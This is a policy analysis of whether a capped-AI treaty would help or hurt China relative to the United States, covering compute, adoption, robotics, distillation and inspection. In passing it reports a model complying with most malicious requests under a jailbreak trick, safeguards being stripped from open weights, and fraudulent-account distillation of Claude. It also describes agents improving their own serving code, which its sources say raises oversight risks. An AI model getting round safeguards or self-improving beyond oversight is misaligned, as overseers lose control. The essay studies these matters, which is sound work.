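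Chinese developers already work hard to get more out of limited compute. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficiency and adoption than on a single race to general intelligence. Chinese companies typically charge less than a fifth of the American price per token, according to *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28* (Baker, 2026). That no longer holds for the most expensive Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, and a low price can reflect thin profits as well as low compute use. But if Chinese models needed only a fifth of the compute for the same task, an American chip advantage of 9 to 1 would shrink to 1.8 to 1 in work done.

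America's computing advantage would shrink only if Americans couldn't use the same models. Many efficient Chinese models are open-weight, so American companies can run them on their own chips and get the full nine units of work. American data centres already run Chinese models for customers around the world. Bresnick (2026) objects in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that this gives China's developers a platform to spread. That is bad for American model companies, but the owners of the data centres get paid whichever model they run.

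Extra compute keeps its value longest in a contest, where the size of one side's lead matters. An accounting firm has a limited number of invoices to process, but an army or network defender facing another country's AI has no fixed amount of work, because each side can answer the other's agents with more of its own. Parrack argues that a ninefold advantage would let the United States put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker and still be ahead elsewhere. That may be too optimistic, since an attacker needs to find only one weakness and a defender has to protect everything. Even so, under a ceiling the United States would have more reason to value its compute for military and cyber work than for office work, where cheap models could give both countries as much AI as they could use.

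## Whether China would gain more from capped AI in wide use

If capped AI became cheap enough for both countries to run as much as they wanted, extra chips would matter less, and the advantage would pass to the country that used AI better. Many analysts expect that to be China. They reason that a ceiling would shift competition from inventing AI to using it, and that China is better at using technology on a large scale, especially in industry.

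In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, argues that competition is already shifting from inventing models to using them, even without a ceiling. He writes that the Chinese models launched around the 2026 Lunar New Year were within a few percent of the leading American ones and cost about a tenth as much to use. When models are that cheap and plentiful, he argues, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them most effectively. He puts the American lead at only two to three months, well below most estimates, but a ceiling would strengthen his argument by stopping American companies from pulling ahead again.

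Slow adoption also supports Graylin's argument. He says the American military can take more than a year to certify a model for national security work, and cites reports that planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude for the 2026 operations against Iran. A ceiling at today's level would, for its first 20 months, have no effect on an organisation that runs 20-month-old models.

### Good users of AI also lose from a ceiling

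A ceiling would not necessarily favour China even if China is better at using AI, because a country that uses AI well would also have gained more from the stronger models that the ceiling rules out. In the invented example below, a country's benefit is the capability of its models multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them. That share is 60 percent in China and 40 percent in America. The ceiling holds both countries' models at a capability of 100, and without it American models would reach 150.

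| | United States | China | China's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ceiling at 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| No ceiling, Chinese models reach 140 | 60 | 84 | 24 |
| No ceiling, Chinese models reach 110 | 60 | 66 | 6 |

If Chinese models would have reached 140 without the ceiling, China loses 24 and the United States loses 20, so China's lead shrinks. If they would have reached only 110, China loses 6 and its lead more than triples. At about 133, the lead stays the same. A ceiling therefore widens the better user's lead only if that country's models would otherwise have been much weaker than its rival's.

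The present lag is closer to the first case. If the 50 points of progress took three and a half years, a seven-month lag would be about 8 points, which would put Chinese models at 142. Chinese models would need to fall much further behind before a ceiling widened China's lead, at least when measured as a difference. Measured as a ratio, the lead grows slightly even in the first case, from 1.4 to 1.5.

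### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through the most industries gets the larger and longer rise in productivity, even if someone else invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other technologies more valuable. Ding's theory differs from an older view that countries rise by dominating the fast-growing industries of their time.

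A general-purpose technology takes decades to spread, because firms have to reorganise their work and find people who can adapt the technology to it. Ding therefore considers "skill infrastructure" most important, meaning the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. Examples include evening lectures at mechanics' institutes during Britain's industrial revolution and computer science degrees in the computer age.

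Most of the reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) agree that Ding's historical cases fit the theory well. Germany had the top chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread machine tools and basic chemical processes through far more industries and became the leading economy. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy and produced the productivity boom of the 1990s.

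Ding applied the theory to China and found that the country was weak at spreading technology. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding 2024) argues that assessments of China's rise should give more weight to this ability. A shorter essay, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), sets out the evidence. China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. Ding also counted universities able to train average AI engineers, which he defined as having at least one researcher with one paper at a leading AI conference. For 2020 and 2021, he found 29 in China and 159 in the United States.

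He compared China with the Soviet Union of the 1950s and 1960s, which launched the first satellite and came to spend a larger share of its national income on research than any other country. One study of nine fields ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them.

Ding's work therefore only partly supports those who expect a ceiling to help China. His theory stresses the importance of wide use, but his evidence suggests that the United States is better at achieving it. That evidence is several years old, and the count of universities has surely changed, but he still thinks wide use will decide the contest. In *China vs. USA* (2026), a blog's repost of an interview with the South China Morning Post, he describes a "diffusion marathon" that will last decades.

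Daniel Drezner objects in the roundtable that the diffusion process Ding describes takes longer than any policymaker can plan for. A two-year ceiling would end long before diffusion had a decisive effect, while a twenty-year ceiling might last long enough. Another reviewer, David Kang, points out that China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match the American economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He adds that China's GDP is about 65 percent of America's, and that the efficiency gap is wider.

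A ceiling could also let a slow adopter eventually catch up with a fast one, because capped AI would stop at a fixed general level, whereas the technologies Ding studied kept improving as they spread. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that it might drive its own diffusion. An AI system that could redesign a firm's work and install itself would need few human engineers. A ceiling low enough to prevent this would leave firms dependent on scarce engineers, and Ding found that the United States had a broader supply of them than China.

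The theory is about economic growth. Ding (2023) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that his analysis was less relevant to other ways states use technology for influence. The theory is a poor guide to whether capped AI would help one country's military more than the other's.

### Factories, robots and electricity

The case for China rests mainly on manufacturing. China produces roughly 30 percent of the world's manufactured goods by value, and the United States a little more than half as much. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, while American factories installed almost 38,500, about a ninth as many.

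China had 2,027,200 industrial robots at work in 2024, about five times as many as the United States, which had 393,700. China's demand is also spreading beyond its traditional customers. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations rose 44 percent in metal and machinery and 38 percent in the car industry, compared with 16 percent in electronics, which is still the largest buyer.

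The United States, however, has more robots per worker. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* reports 307 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in the United States and 166 in China, which ranks 22nd in the world. The federation had earlier ranked China third, with 470, and a press release from that time, *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*, put China's manufacturing workforce at around 37 million. The new figure uses updated Chinese labour statistics. At 166 per 10,000 workers, China's two million robots imply a workforce of about 122 million, so the old ranking left out more than two thirds of China's manufacturing workers.

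The correction fits Ding's finding that Chinese firms had been slow to adopt robots, but they are adopting them quickly now. China's robot density rose 17 percent in 2024, while North America's rose 4 percent. If China kept up that rate and the United States grew at the North American rate, China would overtake the United States in robot density in about five years.

Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and need no advanced AI, so the numbers show that Chinese companies are willing to automate but don't measure AI use. Humanoid robots depend much more on AI, and China leads in producing them. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 in 2025. Most are probably not doing factory work yet, since Chan describes carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO as still experimenting with humanoids on their assembly lines.

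China also has far more electricity than the United States for factories and data centres, and a ceiling on AI would not reduce this advantage. CSIS reports that China generated 9.5 million gigawatt-hours in 2023, more than twice the American total. According to Chan, China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it built as much as the entire American grid. About 80 percent of the 2025 addition was solar and wind, which produce much less than their rated capacity over a year.

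### What AI has done for Chinese plants

A ceiling would do little harm to many uses of AI in factories. A system that spots faulty welds or predicts when a bearing will fail depends more on good data about welds and bearings than on general intelligence. A ceiling might even speed up adoption. Fitting AI into a production line can take months of testing, and a manager who expects a much better model next year has a reason to wait. A ceiling would remove that reason for American managers as well as Chinese ones.

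Factories may also help improve AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how cheap open models let Chinese firms put AI into factories, logistics and robots, which generate real-world data. Developers can use such data to train better systems. Under a ceiling, developers could keep improving specialised systems this way if the treaty exempted those systems, as MIRI's draft does.

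There is little evidence that Chinese plants have become more productive. Zhu (2026), in *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, finds that AI is moving into core production work but is still at an early stage, that most of the benefit is in efficiency, and that data and engineering are the main constraints. Ding's theory would predict the engineering constraint. China Innovation Watch reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that the share of industrial companies using AI rose from 9.6 to 47.5 percent in a year. The figure comes without a definition of "using AI", and such a fast rise probably includes many companies with a single trial project.

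Yicai Global's opinion article *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth* gives an estimate for 2025 and 2026, but the estimate includes AI investment and sales of AI phones and computers as well as gains from using AI. For the United States, JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that the productivity gains meant to justify spending on AI haven't yet appeared in the wider economy. So far, the claim that Chinese factories will get more out of AI than American offices is based mostly on expectation.

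### The AI Plus plan

The Chinese government is trying to bring AI into wide use. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The targets are for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, with a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Kong and Li (2026) explain in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* that the government first outlined the idea in 2024 and has since written it into the recommendations for the five-year plan that runs to 2030.

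A ceiling near today's level would leave nearly all of this legal. The Chinese computer scientist Gong Ke pointed out in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* that the policy document never mentions artificial general intelligence or chips.

Meeting the targets wouldn't guarantee much, because the plan doesn't define penetration. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could pass 70 percent without changing how its factories work. The plan is also very broad. Sheehan notes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that its section on people's livelihoods covers both medical diagnosis and AI for "spiritual comfort and companionship".

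Chinese officials have already rushed to adopt AI once, after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. By March, according to a Chinese think tank, 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed its models. But demand soon fell, according to an investigation by the Chinese outlet Leiphone, which Ding's newsletter ChinAI translated that summer in *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*. State companies and local governments had mostly bought "all-in-one machines", computers with DeepSeek already installed. Of the vendors that Leiphone asked about, only one had made a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute. Enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Ding thinks many early buyers only wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek.

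That was one product in one year, and the models have improved a lot since. But it shows how official enthusiasm can raise adoption figures without doing much for productivity. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, expects that the plan could produce huge growth but also accelerate social unrest. If he is right, Beijing might want to spread AI more slowly than its targets imply, with or without a ceiling.

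### Who uses AI more

Surveys of AI use differ on which country is ahead, largely because they measure different things. CSIS compared three of them, and China Innovation Watch published a newer comparison based on figures from CNNIC, the agency that publishes China's official internet statistics.

| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
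| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use at work, Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| CNNIC, December 2025, with an American figure for comparison | People using generative AI | 42.8% | 54.6% |

In the SAS survey, China is well ahead of the United States in the share of organisations that say they use AI, though an organisation can say this when only one team has tried a chatbot. The United States is slightly ahead in the share that report full implementation.

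The McKinsey result that analysts often cite as near parity between firms may instead measure AI use by individuals. In Greater China, 25 percent of respondents regularly used AI for work only and 31 percent for both work and personal purposes, a total of 56 percent. In North America, the figures were 15 and 42 percent, a total of 57 percent. McKinsey therefore seems to have counted respondents who use AI at work. Near parity among respondents to a consultancy's survey is weak evidence about AI use in small factories in Henan or Ohio.

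Microsoft's and CNNIC's figures for China are hard to reconcile. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's rates that China has 150.4 million AI users and the United States has 57.9 million. CNNIC counts 602 million in China, four times as many. Microsoft uses usage data from its own products and adjusts for differences between countries, a method that could easily miss people who use Chinese apps on their phones. CNNIC counts the whole population and probably includes many people who use AI only occasionally. The American figure of 54.6 percent appears to come from a survey of adults aged 18 to 64, so the gap between the countries may be smaller than it looks.

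The United States leads on both measures of use per head, while China has more users on any count. These users give Chinese companies a large market and a lot of data, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has more than 100 million daily users. But the number of users is a poor measure of economic benefit, because China, with 65 percent of America's GDP and four times its population, produces about a sixth as much per person. If AI raised every user's output by the same percentage, China would need about six times as many users as the United States to gain as much in total. It has 2.6 times as many by Microsoft's figures and three to five times as many by CNNIC's, depending on how many Americans outside the survey's age range use AI.

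This calculation is somewhat biased against China because it uses market exchange rates and Chinese people who use AI probably earn more than the average. It also leaves out depth of use, about which less is known. In a Citigroup survey, nearly 70 percent of Chinese respondents used AI agents or chatbots every day, for 49 minutes on average, but formal workplace adoption was still shallow. The Wire China reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, and that open models are hard to track because people can download and adapt them.

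China's lower use of AI today also leaves it more to gain below the ceiling. On Microsoft's figures, if use eventually reached 80 percent of working-age people in both countries, it would rise by about 65 percentage points in China and about 54 in the United States. A long-lasting ceiling would give China time to realize those gains, while a short one would mostly benefit whichever country was already using AI well.

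### Offices, cloud services and scarce chips

Today's models are best at office work, and the American economy has more of it than China's. Graylin cites World Bank data showing that AI could affect over 60 percent of American jobs and about 40 percent of Chinese ones. He treats this as a warning about unemployment, but AI can also raise output in those jobs. If it helped equally in each of them, the American gain per worker would be about 50 percent larger than China's. Harvard D3's summary of a paper by Rithmire and Chen contrasts an American approach that amplifies cognitive work with a Chinese one that puts AI into physical production. Under a ceiling, the American approach would start with the advantage, since models can already do much of that cognitive work.

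America's strong cloud companies also make it easier to deliver AI to businesses. Chinese providers held only 8 percent of the world cloud market in the second quarter of 2025, according to Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. When a cloud provider improves a service, every customer can get the improvement at once, whereas somebody has to update each all-in-one machine separately. CSIS thinks China's low rate of cloud adoption makes it harder to expand and upgrade AI there.

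Chinese customers are also less used to paying for software, which Ding traces partly to the piracy of the 2000s. A column in ThePrint argues that China's free AI services are increasingly hard to make money from, and that large user counts don't amount to lasting economic value. Weak revenue mainly hurts Chinese AI companies, but the country would also suffer if nobody paid to adapt models to particular industries.

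The Chinese government knows about the cloud problem and plans to pool computing power nationally, supervise how local governments use it and move more companies to the cloud, partly to get more work out of scarce chips. The analyst Kendra Schaefer describes the plan in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. Chinese companies are also looking for their own ways around the chip shortage, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026).

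The shortage would ease as capped AI came to need less compute. Factories may not have to wait for that, because a small model that inspects parts can run on a modest chip beside the production line. The shortage would most limit the use of AI agents for office work, which need a lot of compute and which American companies could start using in large numbers immediately.

### If robots need better models

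China's huge stock of robots would be worth more if better AI made the robots more flexible. A conventional robot needs an engineer to program its movements, which is expensive for a small workshop that changes products every month. A robot that could take instructions in ordinary language and handle unfamiliar objects would suit many more businesses. The International Federation of Robotics expects easier programming and progress in AI and machine vision to bring automation to new customers.

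A ceiling would help China in robotics if models below it are good enough to run the robots, but would hurt China if robots need more capable models. Chan told Congress that American companies such as Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind make the best models for robots, but may struggle to match the manufacturing scale of their Chinese counterparts. A ceiling would let Chinese developers catch up in software, while American manufacturers would still have to build a supply chain.

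If useful robots need models above the ceiling, China has more to lose than the United States. An improvement that raised the output of every existing industrial robot by 20 percent would be equivalent to adding about 79,000 robots in the United States and 405,000 in China, which is more than the entire American stock. China also installs nine times as many new robots each year, so its potential loss would grow much faster.

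Nobody knows yet whether robots will need AI more capable than the cap allows. Self-driving cars suggest that a machine can do a difficult physical job without superintelligence. But a household or factory robot has to handle more varied tasks and might depend on a general model for planning. An exemption for robots would be worth more to China than to the United States, and inspectors would have to check that nobody used it to train a stronger general model.

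### Selling capped AI to developing countries

A ceiling could help China most in foreign markets where customers care about price. Once Chinese companies reached the ceiling, customers would choose models by price, reliability and how easily they could run them themselves. The Bank of Finland's *BOFIT Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) reports that four of the five best open-weight models are Chinese. According to Graylin, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 variants. He says Chinese open models are becoming the usual basis for national AI projects in the 150 countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and trade.

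Cost can outweigh distrust of Chinese models even in rich countries. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026), former White House official David Edelman says American companies privately tell him they are uneasy about Chinese models but use them anyway because they cost 5 percent as much. He compares this with 5G mobile networks, where China's manufacturing and role in setting standards left other countries dependent on its equipment.

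The comparison with 5G is limited because replacing a mobile network means replacing its antennas, while a company can often switch AI models much more easily. A country that downloads a Chinese model can also keep using it without paying China. Downloads may still give Beijing some influence over technical standards, but they are a weak measure of China's revenue or of other countries' dependence on it.

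Customers would depend more on China if it sold them chips along with models. A contributor to a discussion published by Harvard Kennedy School asks what would happen to American influence if DeepSeek and Huawei built a shared system of models, chips and applications in China and exported it to poorer countries. DeepSeek has already adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips. But Huawei can't yet make enough chips for China, and exports would worsen the shortage there. In the first years of a ceiling, much of the Chinese AI used abroad would probably run on American chips.

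## What China would lose by accepting a ceiling

The argument that China would lose more than the United States centers on the fear that a ceiling would keep China behind for good. If that happened, success with cheap capped AI would be poor compensation. People who make this argument add that Chinese labs would lose the American advances they learn from, that inspectors would see things Beijing has good reason to hide, and that Chinese developers want to build the systems a ceiling would forbid.

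### Which limits keep China second

Some limits would fix the present order and others wouldn't:

| Limit | Effect on China's position |
|---|---|
| Freeze | China stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts |
| Cap on compute per training run, plus a ban on algorithm research | Nearly the same, because American companies keep their stronger models |
| Cap on compute per training run, with research allowed | The lead depends on who finds better algorithms |
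| Cap on the share of compute spent on research | American labs keep their faster research |
| Fixed ceiling above the best American model | China draws level unless something else holds it back |
| Ceiling that keeps rising | American labs probably reach each new level first |

Chip controls are the most likely thing to hold China back under a fixed ceiling. Amodei wants to keep them while negotiating, and Anthropic wants Washington to tighten them. But they could only delay China in reaching the ceiling. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate behind MIRI's draft, a country with a ninth of its rival's compute needs two years to make up the difference. A Chinese lab whose American counterpart has 3.5 times as much compute would need about 14 months, and at 17 to 1, the ratio in Rhodium Group's strictest scenario, it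 would need a little over two and a half years. A lab could also make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. Chip controls would therefore keep China second only if the ceiling was short-lived, kept rising or came with a ban on algorithm research.

A safety condition could also hold China back. OpenAI wants labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and Chinese labs would start from a weak position. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cited CAISI's finding that one version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

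Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. If that counted as failing the test, Chinese developers would have to keep their best models closed to advance, and would lose much of their appeal abroad. Poor safeguards are easier to fix than this. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese developer Z.AI (also called Zhipu), listed "extreme safety governance" among four research priorities in an internal letter, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

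How much China would lose by staying second depends on its chance of coming first without a deal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). If he is right, China would give up no real chance of taking the lead by accepting a freeze.

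Suppose, with invented figures, that finishing first is worth 100 to China, finishing level 70 and finishing second 40. A race that China has a 10 percent chance of winning is then worth 46. A freeze that keeps China second would leave it 6 worse off than the race, while a ceiling that lets it draw level would leave it 24 better off. Beijing would lose from that kind of ceiling only if it rated its chance of winning above 50 percent. But if chip controls held China below the ceiling throughout, the ceiling would be no better for it than the freeze. Beijing should therefore care at least as much about what happens to the chip controls as about the height of the ceiling.

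### How much Chinese labs learn from American ones

Lifland and colleagues expect an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less to copy and steal. Chinese labs also learn by reading American papers and hiring people who have worked in American labs. Anthropic says these labs also use American models as research tools, which would help them even if they never trained on the outputs.

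Distillation is the best-documented channel. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). On 8 September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

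EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the newer counts from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The counts don't all cover periods of the same length, so daily averages are easier to compare:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
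| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.AI | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These numbers show that distillation is common, but they don't measure how much it has improved Chinese models. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许 (2026) describes a more useful test that Anthropic ran. A model trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a standard programming test, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent, failing about 44 percent more tasks. The full reasoning is clearly valuable, but a lab that gets only summaries can still build a model that programs well.

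Chinese officials and experts reject the accusations, though they don't quite deny the practice. The Foreign Ministry credits China's progress to self-reliance. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless, but also described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a similar defence in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". This defence may be a good answer to the charge of wrongdoing, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs could do without distillation.

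Beijing has also accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Both accusations could be true, in which case American developers would also lose something if Chinese AI development stalled, although a leader usually has less to learn from a weaker model.

Chan (2026) makes a better argument for Chinese independence. He told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so much and doesn't fully explain China's progress. He pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise, and to the large number of Chinese researchers at leading conferences. EconoTimes cites a sample of 2025 NeurIPS authors in which 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. China therefore has plenty of researchers who could continue if the Americans stopped, provided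 they had the compute.

Some Chinese labs are also trying to rely less on copying. 未尽研究's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a shift from distillation and reinforcement learning to very large-scale pretraining. The article also reports that ByteDance's leaders have declared "no distillation" internally and want to build even larger models. But Moonshot released K3 in July, at the end of the three months when Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges. A lab can pretrain a model independently and still use distillation in the later stages.

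DeepSeek's researchers have roughly estimated this dependence. They put the lag at three to six months now and nine without copying, which implies that copying saves them three to six months. In the simple version of Gan's model, a follower settles at the distance behind the leader where spillover makes up for its slower research, and halving the rate of spillover doubles that distance. By that formula, copying provides between a third and two thirds of the spillover, and the rest comes through other channels. Lifland and colleagues' claim seems right, because if the American frontier halted, all these channels would eventually have nothing new to pass on. China would still advance, but more slowly. How much more slowly depends on the strength of its own research, which the estimate doesn't measure.

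New protections against distillation are now testing how much Chinese labs depend on it. In October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new protections had cut the data available to distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released that month, was still only about six months behind, but Moonshot would have collected much of its training data before the protections took effect. If Chinese models released in the first half of 2027 remain six months behind, dependence on distillation was probably modest, unless the labs have moved to less protected American models.

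Chinese labs learn from American models, and a joint ceiling would deprive them only of the American advances it prevented. They could keep learning from existing models until they caught up. A ceiling would also save them a large amount of spending on a race that they can't fund from revenue. DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot together earn about $2 billion a year at current rates, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 未尽研究. DeepSeek's founder reportedly hopes to spend about 50 billion yuan of new capital within six months.

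The more Chinese labs depend on American progress, the less China would lose by being frozen in second place, because dependent labs have little chance of overtaking the ones they rely on. If Chinese labs instead make most of their progress themselves, a ceiling would take away a real chance of leading, but a stalled American frontier would hardly slow them. China could suffer moderate losses of both kinds, but not the full extent of both.

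### What inspectors would see

A country can also become less secure by proving that it complies with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm compliance, but what they see may help a rival attack or gain an advantage. If no level of access can confirm compliance without helping the rival too much, the two states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

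The amount of access needed to verify an AI agreement depends on the method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could check on each other. Physical inspections could start immediately, with inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none were removed. Chips could instead report their location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. This might reveal only a general area, but it would require new hardware that a government couldn't tamper with.

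Inspectors would also have to confirm that nobody was using the chips for a forbidden training run. One method is to keep a record of every job and rerun some in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Another is to give inspectors temporary access to code. Since developers can split a training run among several sites, inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Most of the less intrusive methods need years more research, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely on the intrusive ones.

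Considering technology alone, inspection would expose the United States more than China. If inspectors covered the same proportion of chips in both countries and the United States had nine times as much compute, about nine tenths of the inspected compute would be American. The American facilities would also hold the more valuable technical secrets. A leaked training method from the leading lab could save a Chinese developer months of work, while American labs would usually gain less from a Chinese leak.

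China has other things to hide, including smuggled chips. If it has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware, as Nanos and colleagues estimate, a complete declaration would confirm the smuggling and might help American investigators find the suppliers, but hiding the chips would violate the treaty from its first day.

Chip factories are also sensitive, because Scher and Thiergart want to monitor the supply chain so that nobody can divert new chips. According to Chan, SMIC, Hua Hong and factories linked to Huawei aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. If inspectors learned which machines these factories use and how many working chips they produce, Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls. The United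 States has less to reveal, because TSMC makes most American AI chips in Taiwan.

An attack is also a greater danger for the country with less compute. In Parrack's comparison, if a rival could find and destroy one unit of compute, China would lose all of its capacity and the United States would lose a ninth. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, so inspectors would reveal the most to a rival where China had spread its chips over many small sites.

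Better verification technology would probably protect American secrets before Chinese ones. Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between groups of chips is promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside it but very slow ones to the outside, enough for answering customers in text but not for joining a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code. This would keep American algorithms secret, but China would still have to show where its chips were and how many it had, so Beijing might dislike a system that American companies found comfortable.

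### Whether China wants what a ceiling forbids

China would lose less from a ceiling if Beijing had no interest in the systems above it. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services, and that their goal is not artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. But he said some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI.

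The official position has shifted slightly. The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 calls for the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI, which it treats as separate from building general-purpose models. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and more immediate economic goals still come first. But scientists who want AGI have access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who defines AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

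Chinese labs are more openly ambitious. In March, Xiaomi's lead model developer, Luo Fuli, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In a July letter at Z.AI, Tang listed "fully self-training" as a priority and put AGI research ahead of short-term sales. In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a report on self-improving AI called "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, 2026, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*). By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, a critical path to AGI, though he also warned of new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*).

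Founders have a financial reason to talk like this. Z.AI sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares two days before Tang's letter, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). The sale gives investors a reason to want big promises, but it also provides money to pursue them, which Z.AI has said it will spend by the end of 2027.

爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) describes how Z.AI has already used an agent running on its GLM-5.3 model to help prepare a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, for more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The system went from a first test to handling all customer traffic in two weeks, and its throughput rose 3.2 times. In one case, the agent traced a delay in moving data between chips to a software lock and changed the code, which cut the overhead from over 30 percent to under 1 percent. Engineers still set the goals, built the tests that the agent learned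 from and reviewed risky changes. Tang said the work was far from full self-improvement, but that a minimal loop had appeared in which the model improves the system that runs it.

This example suggests that rules against AI-led AI research could be especially harmful to China. The work brought hardware use and cost per token close to those of mainstream Nvidia systems, so the agent helped make up for weaker chips. A strict rule might ban such work because each finished task can also become training material for the next model. A looser rule would allow it as ordinary engineering, but inspectors would then have to judge when an agent had moved from cutting costs to raising capability.

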